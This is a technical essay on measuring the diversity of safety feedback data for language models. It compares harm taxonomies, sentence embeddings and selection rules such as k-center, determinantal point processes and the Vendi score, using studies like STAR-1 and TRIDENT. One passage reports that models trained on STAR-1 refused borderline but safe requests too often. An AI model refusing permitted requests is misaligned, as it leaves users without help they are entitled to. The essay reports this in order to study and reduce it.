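# Choosing the representation in which the diversity of safety feedback data is measured

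## What it means for safety feedback data to be diverse

Safety feedback data are the prompts, responses and judgements that developers use to train a language model to behave safely. For example, the model should decline to write a phishing email but still explain to a bank customer how phishing works. Many of the judgements come from human annotators and some come from other models. There are usually more candidate items than annotators have time to judge or the developer wants to pay to train on. The full set of candidates is the *pool*, and the number of items the developer can label or train on is the *budget*.

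Developers often try to fill the budget with a diverse set of requests, since five hundred rewordings of one request would use it up and probably teach the model little beyond the first few. Measuring diversity requires a *representation*, a rule that turns each request into a label or a list of numbers so that a computer can compare them. The rule might assign a harm category from a written list, such as fraud or self-harm. It might produce a sentence embedding, which is a vector from a general-purpose text encoder, or a hidden state, which is the vector of activations inside the language model at some layer and token. It might also produce a gradient feature, a compressed form of the parameter change that training on the item would cause. Two prompts can be near-duplicates in one representation and far apart in another, so "diverse" has a different meaning in each. The choice of representation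 can therefore determine whether a diverse set contains plenty of examples of rare, severe harms or almost none.

### The data and the training losses

The simplest item is a prompt with a safe response. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, a defence against fine-tuning that strips a model of its safeguards, built a pool of this kind from four datasets of harmful prompts by keeping the harmful queries together with their safe responses. A model learns from such items by supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the given response $y$ to the prompt $x$, token by token:

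$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response.

The other common item is a *preference pair*, a prompt with two responses, one of which an annotator has marked as better. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people find interactive feedback much easier to give than demonstrations and can judge behaviour they could not produce well themselves. The older way to use the pairs is to fit a separate reward model to them, then train the language model by reinforcement learning to score well on it.

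Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal as the older one: maximise a reward $r(x,y)$ while paying a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for that goal, $\pi_r$, takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by a factor $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

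$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is expensive to estimate. However, the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of human comparisons, puts the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function. Only the difference of two rewards for the same prompt appears there, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, and what remains is the DPO loss:

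$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l))\big)\right]$$

Here $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for response $y$ to the reference model's. Training pushes up the probability of the preferred response and pushes down that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference model. The gradient weights each pair by how badly the model currently orders the two responses. If the model starts as a copy of the reference, every pair starts with a weight of one half. A pair's weight falls to about 0.02 once the term inside $\sigma$ has grown to 4. So if a model generalises from one pair to its near-copies, the copies soon contribute very little, which is a good reason not to pay for them.

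The loss is an average over the pairs the developer selected, and it has no term for severity. A pair about a mild insult therefore starts with the same weight as a pair about a nerve agent. Developers can emphasize severe harms only through the pairs they select or by adding weights.

### Representation, similarity and rule

A method for picking a diverse set involves three choices, which papers tend to present together: a representation, a similarity measure that turns two represented items into a single number, and a selection rule that uses those numbers to pick a subset. In SPARD, for instance, Chen and colleagues represent each item by the average of the model's last-layer hidden states, measure similarity by cosine (with a weight for relevance to the task), and select a subset by greedily maximising a determinant. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) also uses a determinant,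 but applies it to differences between the hidden states of two responses and uses another similarity measure. If one of these methods beats random selection, that result alone doesn't show which of the choices was responsible.

The choice of similarity measure also affects how diverse a dataset appears. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, whereas Euclidean distance depends on both. The Gaussian kernel in DOG-DPO, $\exp(-\|\phi_i - \phi_j\|^2 / 2w^2)$, has a width $w$. If the width is too small, every item looks unique, and if it is very large, all items look the same. Cosine similarities can also fall in a narrow range. When Chen and colleagues measured each safe candidate's highest cosine similarity to a contaminated fine-tuning set, 69% of candidates scored above 0.9, so they raised the scores to a power to spread them out.

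### The selection rules

We write $U$ for the pool, $S$ for the selected set, $\phi_i$ for the representation of item $i$, $d$ for a distance and $s$ for a similarity.

With harm categories the representation is a label, and the obvious thing to do is count. If $p_c$ is the share of selected items in category $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of categories. It equals the number of categories when all have equal shares and 1 when a single category has everything, so a developer who wants to maximise it fills equal quotas. The idea comes from ecology, where the categories are species, and it belongs to a family called the Hill numbers, $D_q = \left(\sum_c p_c^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$, with $e^H$ as the limit at $q = 1$. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, explain that orders below 1 give more weight to rare species and large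 orders more weight to common ones.

The order $q$ strongly affects how much rare harms count. For example, a set of 1,000 items with 970 about fraud and 10 in each of three other categories has an effective number of categories of 1.18 at $q = 1$ and 3.25 at $q = 0.1$. Replacing all ten items in one of the small categories with fraud items lowers the score to 2.47 at $q = 0.1$, but only to 1.12 at $q = 1$. A developer who monitors plain entropy, which corresponds to $q = 1$, could therefore miss the loss of a whole category of harm.

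Farthest-point selection, or *k-center*, works from a distance instead of labels. It looks for the set that leaves no pool item far from a selected one:

$$\min_{S} \max_{i \in U} \min_{j \in S} d(i,j)$$

The inner part, the largest distance from any pool item to its nearest selected item, is the covering radius. Exact solutions are too expensive, so in practice the rule is greedy: at each step, add the item whose nearest selected item is farthest away. If $d$ is a proper metric, the greedy radius is at most twice the best possible one. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, justified the rule for image classifiers with a theorem. Assuming zero error on the labelled items, the gap between the average loss on the pool and on the labelled set is, with probability $1-\gamma$, at most

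$$\delta(\lambda^\ell + \lambda^\eta L C) + \sqrt{L^2 \log(1/\gamma)/2n}$$

where $\delta$ is the covering radius, $\lambda^\ell$ and $\lambda^\eta$ limit how fast the loss and the label probabilities change with distance, $L$ is the largest possible loss, $C$ the number of classes and $n$ the size of the pool.

In *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, Equilbey (2026) re-examined the proof and found that the representation with the smallest radius is not necessarily the best. Changing the distance changes the radius and both constants together, so raw radii can't be compared across representations. With deterministic labels, the bound is also uninformative unless the radius is smaller than the distance between the two closest items of different classes, divided by $C$. That distance is probably tiny for safety data in many representations, because a harmless request and a harmful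 one can differ by a few words. In Equilbey's experiments on synthetic data and images of digits, the radius did not rank selections consistently with the gap it is supposed to control.

Greedy k-center also poses a practical problem because, by construction, it selects outliers first. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that early picks from photographs included aeroplanes against odd backgrounds, an overexposed sunset, and cars half hidden by bushes. In safety data, the method would select a severe request early if it lies far from other requests in the representation, but it would also select garbled text early, and a severe request that sits among ordinary ones would get no priority.

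*Facility location* replaces the worst case with a sum over the pool:

$$\max_{S} \sum_{i \in U} \max_{j \in S} s(i,j)$$

The score adds up each pool item's similarity to its closest selected item. The equivalent idea for distances is to minimise the average distance from the pool to the selected set, which is the objective of k-medoids clustering. Equilbey found that greedy k-medoids beat random sampling on the image pools. Adding up similarities can neglect rare harms, because small gains on many common prompts can outweigh large gains on a few rare ones. Suppose 20 prompts in a pool of 10,000 are about a rare harm, and selecting one of them would raise the similarity for all 20 from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 10. Selecting another fraud prompt that raises the similarity for 2,000 fraud prompts from 0.80 to 0.81 gains 20, so the fraud prompt goes in first.

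*K-means sampling* splits the pool into $k$ clusters by minimising $\sum_i \|\phi_i - \mu_{c(i)}\|^2$, the sum of squared distances from each item to the centre of its cluster. The developer then takes the item nearest to each centre or draws at random from every cluster. *Improving greedy core-set configurations for active learning with uncertainty-scaled distances* (2022) compares the first method with greedy k-center. Drawing equally from each cluster works like setting category quotas, except that distances between items define the categories instead of a written list. A rare harm gets its own quota only if its items are far from all others and $k$ is large enough to give them a cluster.

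The *log-determinant objective* puts the similarities of the selected items into a matrix $L_S$ and maximises

$$\log\det(L_S + \varepsilon I)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant and $I$ the identity matrix. The determinant is the squared volume that the items' feature vectors span. Long vectors that point in different directions enclose a large volume, and two nearly parallel vectors flatten it. A *determinantal point process* (DPP) is the random version, in which a subset $S$ comes up with probability

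$$P(S) = \frac{\det(L_S)}{\det(I + L)}$$

with $L$ the matrix for the whole pool. Physicists first used DPPs to model beams of fermions, as *A determinantal point process for column subset selection* (2018) recounts. A variant called the k-DPP fixes the size of the subset, which suits a budget.

Finding the subset with the largest determinant again takes too much computation, so developers build a subset greedily. With $\varepsilon$ left out, adding item $i$ multiplies the determinant by $L_{ii} - v_i^\top L_S^{-1} v_i$, where $v_i$ lists its similarities to the items already in the set. This factor measures the part of the new item that the current set doesn't span. Developers can also include a score $q_i$ for each item, such as its relevance, signal strength or severity, by setting $L_{ij} = q_i q_j K_{ij}$. The determinant then gains a factor $q_i^2$ for every selected item. If the similarity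 is a plain dot product of vectors with $m$ coordinates, any set of more than $m$ items has determinant zero without $\varepsilon$, so the objective needs $\varepsilon$ to be usable for sets that large.

The *Vendi Score*, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, carries the ecologists' effective number over to items without categories. Take the matrix $K$ of similarities among $n$ items, where each item has similarity 1 with itself, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. They are non-negative and sum to one, so they can take the place of category shares:

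$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

If items in the same category have similarity 1 and all others 0, the nonzero eigenvalues are the category shares and the Vendi score equals $e^H$. It also has the same problem with rare categories, which Pasarkar and Dieng address in the same way, with Vendi scores of order $q$ below 1. The score requires only a similarity function, with no list of harms or reference data, so the same formula can be used on embeddings, hidden states or gradients (for gradients it is called G-Vendi).

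K-center, facility location and k-means measure *coverage*, which is how much of the pool has a selected item nearby. The log-determinant and the Vendi Score depend only on the selected items and measure *diversity* in the strict sense, which is how different those items are from one another.

### Two items, worked through

For two items with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues of $K/2$ are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$, and the determinant of $K$ is $1 - s^2$.

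| Similarity | Vendi Score | Determinant | Log-determinant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (identical) | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 0.19 | −1.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| 0 (orthogonal) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both measures rise as the items move apart, but they treat duplicates differently. Adding an exact copy of one item to the orthogonal pair lowers the Vendi Score only from 2 to 1.89, because the set still holds two kinds of item, though in less even shares. The determinant falls from 1 to 0, because it is 0 for any set with a duplicate, however varied the other items are. Adding $\varepsilon = 0.01$ makes the log-determinant of two identical items −3.9 instead of minus infinity.

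Now suppose the two items are a request for an email that impersonates a bank and a request for a fake earthquake appeal. A representation by harm category labels both as fraud, so their similarity is 1 and the pair counts as one item. If a sentence encoder instead gives them a cosine similarity of 0.5, they count as 1.75 items, and a rule that rejected the second request as a duplicate under the first representation may accept it.

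### What has to exist before annotators answer

A developer may choose which data to label, before any judgements exist, to save annotators' time. Pruning data that people have already labelled saves training compute but no annotators' time. *Selection via Proxy* (2019) uses a small model to pick data for a larger one in both cases. The developer retrains the small model after each new batch of labels when choosing what to label, but when pruning can train it on the entire labelled dataset first.

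Preference data have an intermediate stage, when the responses exist but people haven't compared them yet. In the DPO pipeline of Rafailov and colleagues, the model generates two responses to each prompt and people then compare them, so a developer can look at the responses before paying for a comparison. The table sorts the representations by the data required to compute them.

| Representation | What it needs | Usable for choosing what to label? |
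| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence embedding of the prompt | The prompt and an off-the-shelf encoder | Yes |
| Harm category or severity level | The prompt and a classifier's label | Yes, subject to the classifier's errors |
| Hidden state of the prompt | The prompt and a forward pass through the model | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder features of the prompt (a hidden state rewritten as a few active features) | The same forward pass and a trained autoencoder | Yes |
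| Embedding or hidden state of a response | A sampled response, plus an encoder or a forward pass | Yes, after sampling |
| Gradient feature for supervised fine-tuning | A target response, a forward pass and a backward pass | Only if a sampled response stands in for the one a person would write |
| Preference direction (hidden state of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one) | Two sampled responses, forward passes and a preference label | No, only for pruning |
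| Gradient feature for DPO | Two sampled responses, forward and backward passes and a preference label | No, only for pruning |

The preference direction can be partly determined without labels, because two unlabelled responses fix it up to its sign. However, Zhang and colleagues selected 30,000 pairs from a pool of 259,000 that were all labelled, and Chen and colleagues chose among prompts that already had safe responses. Both studies pruned existing datasets, so a developer with unlabelled prompts can't assume the same gains.

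There is some direct evidence, though not from safety training, that the representation matters more than the selection rule. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (Du, Song et al., 2025) tested three representations with several selection algorithms. Each combination kept 30% of the data, so two random selections would share about 30% of their items. On a hate-speech dataset, a rule that seeks difficult items and a rule that seeks items relevant to the validation data shared 79% of their selections when both used gradients. When the difficulty rule was run once on gradients and once on hidden states, the two selections shared 26% of their items, slightly less than chance. Rules that seek diversity were less sensitive to the representation, so the choice may matter less for diversity than these results suggest.

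These were small models fine-tuned for single tasks. Overlap is also a crude measure for safety purposes, because two selections can share few items and still have the same mix of harms, or share 79% of their items and differ on the rare category that matters. A developer needs to know how changing the representation, with the selection rule and budget held fixed, changes which harms end up in the selected set.

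## Counting harm categories

The simplest representation is a written list of harms, or taxonomy. An annotator or a classifier gives each item one or more labels from the list, and items count as different if their labels differ. Coverage is the share of categories that contain at least one selected item, and the effective number of categories shows how evenly the selected items are spread across categories. Both measures depend only on the labels, so they don't reflect other differences between items, such as their wording or how bad the harm would be.

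### The lists

Published lists differ in length and in how they group harms. *PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) labels 265,000 question-answer pairs with 19 categories and grades their severity. *LANGUAGE MODELS ARE HOMER SIMPSON!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) introduces CatQA, a test set of 550 harmful questions based on the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses eight categories for a small training set, chosen after a survey of earlier lists and company policies. Two of its source datasets, HEx-PHI and BeaverTails, have 11 and 14 categories.

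| List | Categories | How it divides harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STAR-1 | 8 | Hacking, fraud and drug trafficking share a category |
| HEx-PHI | 11 | Fraud and financial harm are separate |
| CatQA | 11, each with 5 subcategories | Malware has a category to itself, with subcategories such as spyware and adware |
| BeaverTails | 14 | Financial crime and drug abuse are separate |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 19 | Economic crime and white-collar crime are separate |

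A developer can't tell from the number of categories whether the worst harms have their own. CatQA puts questions about making nerve gas under "Physical Harm", along with self-harm and assault, and separates them only by subcategory. STAR-1's "Sexual / Adult" category covers both ordinary pornography and sexual content involving minors. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, has 14 categories, including separate ones for child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons.

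Giving every subcategory the same number of items is also a policy decision, even if unintended. CatQA has ten questions per subcategory, so it has 50 questions on tailored financial advice and ten on weapon making. That may be fine for a test set that reports a score per category, but a training set built the same way would have five times as many examples about financial advice as about weapon making.

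Longer lists separate more harms, but their categories overlap more. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55. Ji and colleagues also found strong associations between privacy violation and cybercrime, and between insults and discrimination. They describe a trade-off between fine and distinct categories, and their annotators sometimes labelled the same kind of question-answer pair differently. If two categories mostly contain the same kind of request, equal quotas give that kind a double share.

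### Stratified selection

Selecting by category takes four steps.

1. **Label the pool.** A classifier or a general language model reads each item along with the category definitions. It matters what the item is. Ji and colleagues labelled question-answer pairs, so their categories describe the harm in the pair. A developer who is choosing prompts for annotators must label the prompt alone.
2. **Settle multiple labels.** A request for a deceptive email that steals banking details is both fraud and a privacy violation. The developer can keep one label, count the item in both cells, or count it as half an item in each. Keeping the rarer label protects small cells. Counting the item twice lets it fill two quotas, and the shares then add up to more than one, so the developer has to rescale them before computing an entropy. Making a new cell for each combination of labels soon becomes impractical,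 since 19 categories have more than 500,000 possible combinations.
3. **Set a share for each cell.** With budget $B$, weights $w_c$ that sum to one, and $N_c$ pool items in category $c$, the first allocation is $n_c = \min(N_c, w_c B)$. Equal weights give the most even selection, while weights proportional to $N_c$ reproduce the pool's imbalance. If a cell runs out, the developer divides the unused places among the others. For example, with 1,000 places and eight equal cells, each gets 125. A category with only 40 items leaves 85 places, or about 12 more for each of the other seven.
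4. **Sample within the cell.** The draw can be random, or the developer can apply a rule such as k-center inside each cell, using a second representation.

### STAR-1

Wang and colleagues wanted a small dataset that would make reasoning models safer without making them much worse at reasoning. They collected 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 public sources, then removed duplicates in three passes by matching word sequences, comparing word frequencies, and comparing sentence embeddings. This left 40,961 instructions. The sources were not fully independent, because at least five of them had sampled from the same set of red-team conversations that Anthropic had collected.

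GPT-4o then assigned each instruction to one or more of the eight categories. Wang and colleagues wrote a policy for each category and gave the instruction and the relevant policy to DeepSeek-R1, which produced a reasoning trace and an answer. The label therefore affected the training response as well as the count. GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 10 for safety, use of the relevant rules, and accurate reasoning. Only 2,368 items received full marks on all three.

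In the last step, Wang and colleagues balanced the dataset by repeatedly removing the item with the highest discard score until 1,000 items remained. For each item $x$, let $p_s(x)$ be the share of the current dataset that comes from its source and $p_c(x)$ the share in its category. The discard score is $p_s(x)\,p_c(x)$, or zero if the item's source or category has a below-average share. They call the score a probability but use it to rank items. An item from a source with 30% of the data, in a category with 25%, scores 0.075. An item from the same source in a category with 3% scores zero and is not removed as long as its category stays below average.

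This rule protects small categories but can't restore items that were already removed. The quality filter had removed 94% of the items, and at that rate a category with 200 instructions would have about 12 left before balancing started. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the final set isn't uniform, because some categories had few items with top scores. The formula also gives the same score to every item with the same source and category, even if one is a new request and another is a paraphrase.

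They fine-tuned five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and measured the share of safe responses on four benchmarks.

| Model | Safe before, % | Safe after, % | Change in reasoning score, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | −1.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | −3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | −1.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | −1.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | +1.3 |

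Training on STAR-1 raised safety by an average of 40 points and lowered reasoning by an average of 1.1. These are large effects for 1,000 items, but it's hard to attribute any of them to the category balancing. On the two smallest models, Wang and colleagues compared STAR-1 with SafeChain, an older dataset of 40,000 items, and with 1,000 of their own items that had lower quality scores. STAR-1 beat SafeChain by 20.9 points and the lower-scoring items by 11.9. They attribute the gains to the policy-based reasoning and the strict filter. They didn't compare STAR-1 with 1,000 top-scoring items chosen without balancing, which would show whether balancing helped. It's also hard to judge the effect on the rarest harms from averages over whole benchmarks.

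### Where the count breaks

Merging categories can hide a severe harm inside a broad cell. Suppose a developer samples 125 prompts for each of eight cells. The pool has 4,000 prompts about violence, and 40 of them concern weapons that could kill thousands of people. A random draw for the violence cell contains 1.25 of these weapon prompts on average, and about 28% of draws contain none. Whether or not a draw includes any, all eight cells are full and the effective number is 8. If the weapon prompts had a ninth cell, each cell would have 111 places and the sample would include all 40.

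Splitting every category would divide a budget of 1,000 items into about 18 for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories, and many pools won't have 18 good items for some of them. It makes more sense to split off the few harms that the developer must not miss and leave the others merged.

Category counts also don't separate paraphrases from distinct requests. A cell with 125 rewordings of one request counts as full, just like a cell with 125 separate schemes. Category labels can't fix this, because the items do belong in the same category. Developers need a finer representation to tell items within a cell apart. STAR-1 used word matching and embeddings for this before any counting began.

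A harm that isn't on the list can be missing from the selection without lowering the count. Ji and colleagues admit that their 19 categories may not cover every harm, and that fields such as medicine, law and finance carry risks that the list doesn't fully capture. In STAR-1, GPT-4o labelled instructions "Other" if they fit none of the eight categories, and Wang and colleagues dropped them to remove harmless and contested requests, such as politically controversial ones. A new kind of harm would probably have been labelled "Other" and dropped too. An easy precaution is to give "Other" a small quota and have people read what is in it.

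These lists also omit harmless requests, so a selection perfectly balanced over eight kinds of harm can still teach a model to refuse too much. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this in models trained on STAR-1. They had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful instructions as harmless ones with similar wording, and added up to 915 of these to the training set. On a test of borderline but safe requests, two models then avoided needless refusals 78.1% of the time, up from 68.9%, while their average safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

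Labelling errors distort small categories the most. Suppose a pool of 10,000 prompts has 4,000 about fraud and 50 about weapons, and a classifier finds 90% of the prompts in each category but also wrongly includes 1% of all other prompts. The prompts labelled as fraud would include 3,600 correct ones and 60 wrong ones, so 98% would be correct. The prompts labelled as weapons would include 45 correct ones and about 100 wrong ones, so only 31% would be correct. If a developer filled a quota of 40 weapons prompts by drawing at random from those labels, only about 12 would be about weapons, though the developer's table would show 40.

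Real classifiers often make mistakes on long lists of categories. Ji and colleagues' classifier matched the full set of category labels on 71.3% of items, and they blame human biases and overlapping categories for the weaker results. In the example above, a person could read the weapons cell in an afternoon and remove the mistakes, but they would have to search the other 9,855 prompts to find the five weapon prompts that the classifier missed.

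### Varied wording, narrow harms

Even an imperfect list of harm categories can show gaps that measures of wording miss. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *TRIDENT* that builders of safety datasets often vary the vocabulary but neglect the range of harms. The team compared six older datasets with their TRIDENT-CORE, a set of 26,311 harmful instructions paired with safe responses. They had a language model write scenarios and invent personas for each of Llama Guard 3's 14 categories, then ask questions in character. They kept only instructions that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe, and removed instructions worded very similarly to others.

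For each dataset, Wu and colleagues computed several measures of word variety. They also had GPT-4o-mini sort the instructions into 100 categories of malicious intent, and re-sorted the datasets under two other lists, one of which has seven categories. The table below converts their category shares and entropies into effective numbers. (Their entropies for the 100 categories exceed $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, the maximum in nats, so they must be in bits, and the effective number is $2^H$.) The last column gives the attack success rate after training on each dataset, averaged over seven test sets. Wu and colleagues define that rate as the share of responses that GPT-4o-mini gives the worst harm score, 5 out of 5.

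| Dataset | Word variety (segment type-token ratio) | Effective categories, of 7 | Effective categories, of 100 | Attack success after training, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AART | 0.27 | 1.9 | 37 | 12 |
| AttaQ | 0.39 | 2.5 | 34 | 13 |
| SAFE_RLHF | 0.45 | 3.1 | 38 | 19 |
| WildChat | 0.53 | 4.0 | 47 | 17 |
| HH_RLHF | 0.53 | 4.2 | 46 | 32 |
| WildBreak | 0.56 | 5.6 | 45 | 10 |
| TRIDENT-CORE | 0.55 | 6.5 | 74 | 7 (with jailbreaks added) |

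The first three columns of numbers support the argument. WildChat, HH_RLHF and TRIDENT-CORE have nearly the same word variety, but under the seven-category list, 55% of WildChat is sexual content and 55% of HH_RLHF is violence, while no category exceeds 28% of TRIDENT-CORE. The ranking also depends on the list, since WildBreak is well ahead of WildChat with seven categories and slightly behind it with 100. TRIDENT-CORE has an advantage on the longer list because GPT-4o derived the 100 categories from the same 14 that Wu and colleagues used to generate the data. Its lead on the lists they took from other researchers is better evidence of its diversity.

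The last column gives less support to category counting. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 items from each dataset. Before fine-tuning, 38% of the model's responses had the worst harm score. TRIDENT-EDGE, a version of their dataset with jailbreak tactics added, did best. They report that its attack success rate was 20% lower than that of the best older dataset, although the averages in the table, 7% and 10%, give a reduction of about 30%. But the jailbreaks could account for much of the reduction, and one of the seven test sets came from TRIDENT-EDGE itself. Of the seven older datasets, AART covers the fewest effective categories, yet it led to fewer successful attacks than WildChat. Differences in the responses can't easily explain this, because Wu and colleagues generated the responses for both datasets with the same method. Perhaps learning to refuse one kind of harmful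 request generalises fairly well to others.

A more direct test compared training on two categories, violent and non-violent crime, with training on a random sample from all 14. The model trained on two categories did somewhat better on those two and worse on the others. This suggests that training on some harms generalises only partly to others and that including data from the other categories helps, at least when the test uses the same list of categories as the training data.

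Wording also mattered. Wu and colleagues made two low-variety versions of TRIDENT-CORE, one by picking the instructions most similar to each other and one by rewriting instructions in simpler words. After training on 3,000 items, the average attack success rate was 19% with either version and 12% with ordinary TRIDENT-CORE. Near-copies within the cells therefore probably make safety training less effective, although picking similar instructions may also have narrowed the range of harms.

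### The case for keeping a list

We think the strongest argument for a taxonomy is that people can audit it. A reviewer can open the cell for self-harm, read the 40 prompts in it, and dispute a label or a quota by pointing to a written definition. It is much harder to dispute a distance between two vectors this way. The written list also makes some omissions obvious before training starts, because a reviewer can see an empty row in a table without computing any statistics.

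The definitions also stay the same when the developer retrains the model, so counts from different training rounds are comparable as long as the labelling is stable. Switching to a newer classifier can move items between cells even if the data hasn't changed, so a developer should keep the old labels or relabel the entire pool.

Finally, developers can use a list of harm categories to set policy priorities. To give weapons four times the share of adware, a developer changes two weights $w_c$, and people who have never trained a model can debate whether four is the right number. The categories can also determine how responses are written, as in STAR-1, where a change to the privacy policy would require new responses only for instructions labeled privacy.

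## Sentence embeddings, and dangerous requests that look harmless

Unlike category labels, sentence embeddings can often distinguish 125 rewordings of one fraud request from 125 separate schemes. The angle between two texts' embeddings measures how different the texts are. Nobody has to list the harms first, so even a request that fits no category gets an embedding. The weakness for safety data is that an embedding depends mostly on subject and wording, which a dangerous request can share with a harmless one.

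### How an encoder learns what is similar

An encoder computes a vector for every token in a text and then pools them into one, often by averaging. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, built a filter for harmful prompts on a small encoder with 33 million parameters. It averages the token vectors into 384 numbers and scales the result to length 1. For vectors of length 1, Euclidean distance follows directly from cosine similarity:

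$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$$

Both therefore rank pairs in the same order, and greedy k-center picks the same items with either.

*Contrastive learning* determines which texts end up close together. The encoder's developer collects pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer, and trains on batches of these pairs. For each text, training raises the similarity to its partner relative to the similarity to the other texts in the batch. If $e_i$ is the vector of text $i$ and $e_i^+$ that of its partner, a common form of the loss is

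$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(e_i, e_i^+)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(e_i, e_j^+)/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over all the partners in the batch and $\tau$ is a small constant called the temperature.

*Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 encoders on safety prompts and described where their training pairs come from. One version of SBERT trained on more than a billion sentence pairs. Unsupervised SimCSE passes the same sentence through the network twice, with different units randomly switched off, and pairs the two results. Supervised SimCSE pairs sentences that people have labelled as following from each other, and pushes the embeddings of contradictory sentences apart. Sentence-T5 trains on questions and answers, then on the same kind of labelled sentences. LLM2vec starts from a language model that reads only from left to right, lets it attend in both directions, and then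 applies the SimCSE method. None of these training methods requires anyone to label a request as harmless or dangerous.

Minimizing the loss also seldom requires the encoder to represent intent. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05, a text has a similarity of 0.80 to its partner, and the batch holds 63 other partners on unrelated subjects, each with a similarity of 0.10. The loss is then about 0.00005, so training can reduce it by almost nothing, even if the vector holds no information about what the user wants. If a dangerous request on the same subject, with a similarity of 0.75, replaces one of the 63, the loss rises to 0.31, about 6,000 times as much, and training would push that request away from the text. Random batches seldom contain such a request, so the encoder can usually find the right partner from the subject alone.

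Developers like these vectors because they are quick to compute. The whole *Reflex-Guard* pipeline takes 37.6 milliseconds per prompt, while Ahmed and colleagues report 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, a classifier built on a full language model. Processing 100,000 prompts one at a time would therefore take about an hour with *Reflex-Guard* and seven with Llama Guard 2. The encoder needs only the prompt as input. The vectors also stay fixed because the encoder isn't the model being trained, so distances computed in the first training round are still valid in the fifth, and a new candidate requires only its own embedding.

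### Inside the covering radius

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) calls a request *dual-use* when it looks benign but could have malicious uses, and the user's intent is unclear. JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests with harmless counterparts, has many examples. It pairs a harmless request for an email that asks a user for login credentials with a harmful request to design a phishing email. *The Safety Operator* (2026) notes that answering the harmless request in such a pair can also provide a harmful capability, and that only the intent separates the two requests.

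A toy representation with two coordinates, topic and intent, illustrates the problem. Request A, at (0, 0), is a harmless question about how phishing emails work. Request B, at (0, 1), asks for a working phishing email. Request C, at (1, 0), is a harmless question about growing tomatoes. An encoder that gives intent little weight multiplies the intent coordinate by a small number, here 0.1.

| Pair | Distance with intent scaled by 0.1 | Distance with intent scaled by 1 |
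| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B: same topic, different intent | 0.1 | 1 |
| A and C: different topics, both harmless | 1 | 1 |
| B and C: different topics and intents | 1.005 | 1.41 |

With the small scale, the harmless and the dangerous question about phishing are ten times closer together than the two harmless questions. If a developer selects A and aims for a covering radius of 0.3, B already counts as covered, so the rule does not require adding it. With intent scaled by 1, B lies outside the radius, so the rule requires selecting B or something near it.

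The loss is largest where a few dangerous requests sit among many harmless ones. Suppose a pool of 10,000 prompts contains 100 about email scams, five of them dangerous, and all 100 lie within 0.3 of each other. Any one of them covers the rest. If the rule picks only one, and each is equally likely to be picked, it selects 0.05 dangerous prompts on average. A random draw of 1,000 prompts from the pool would include 0.5 on average, ten times as many. If intent were represented at full scale, the five dangerous prompts would form a separate group, and the rule would have to pick at least one. K-center still selects dangerous requests early when they lie far from everything else, as it does with other outliers.

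A larger budget solves this only slowly. The radius has to fall from 0.3 to below 0.1 to reach B. In a pool that varies along $m$ independent directions, cutting the radius to a third takes roughly $3^m$ times as many items, or 243 times as many when $m = 5$.

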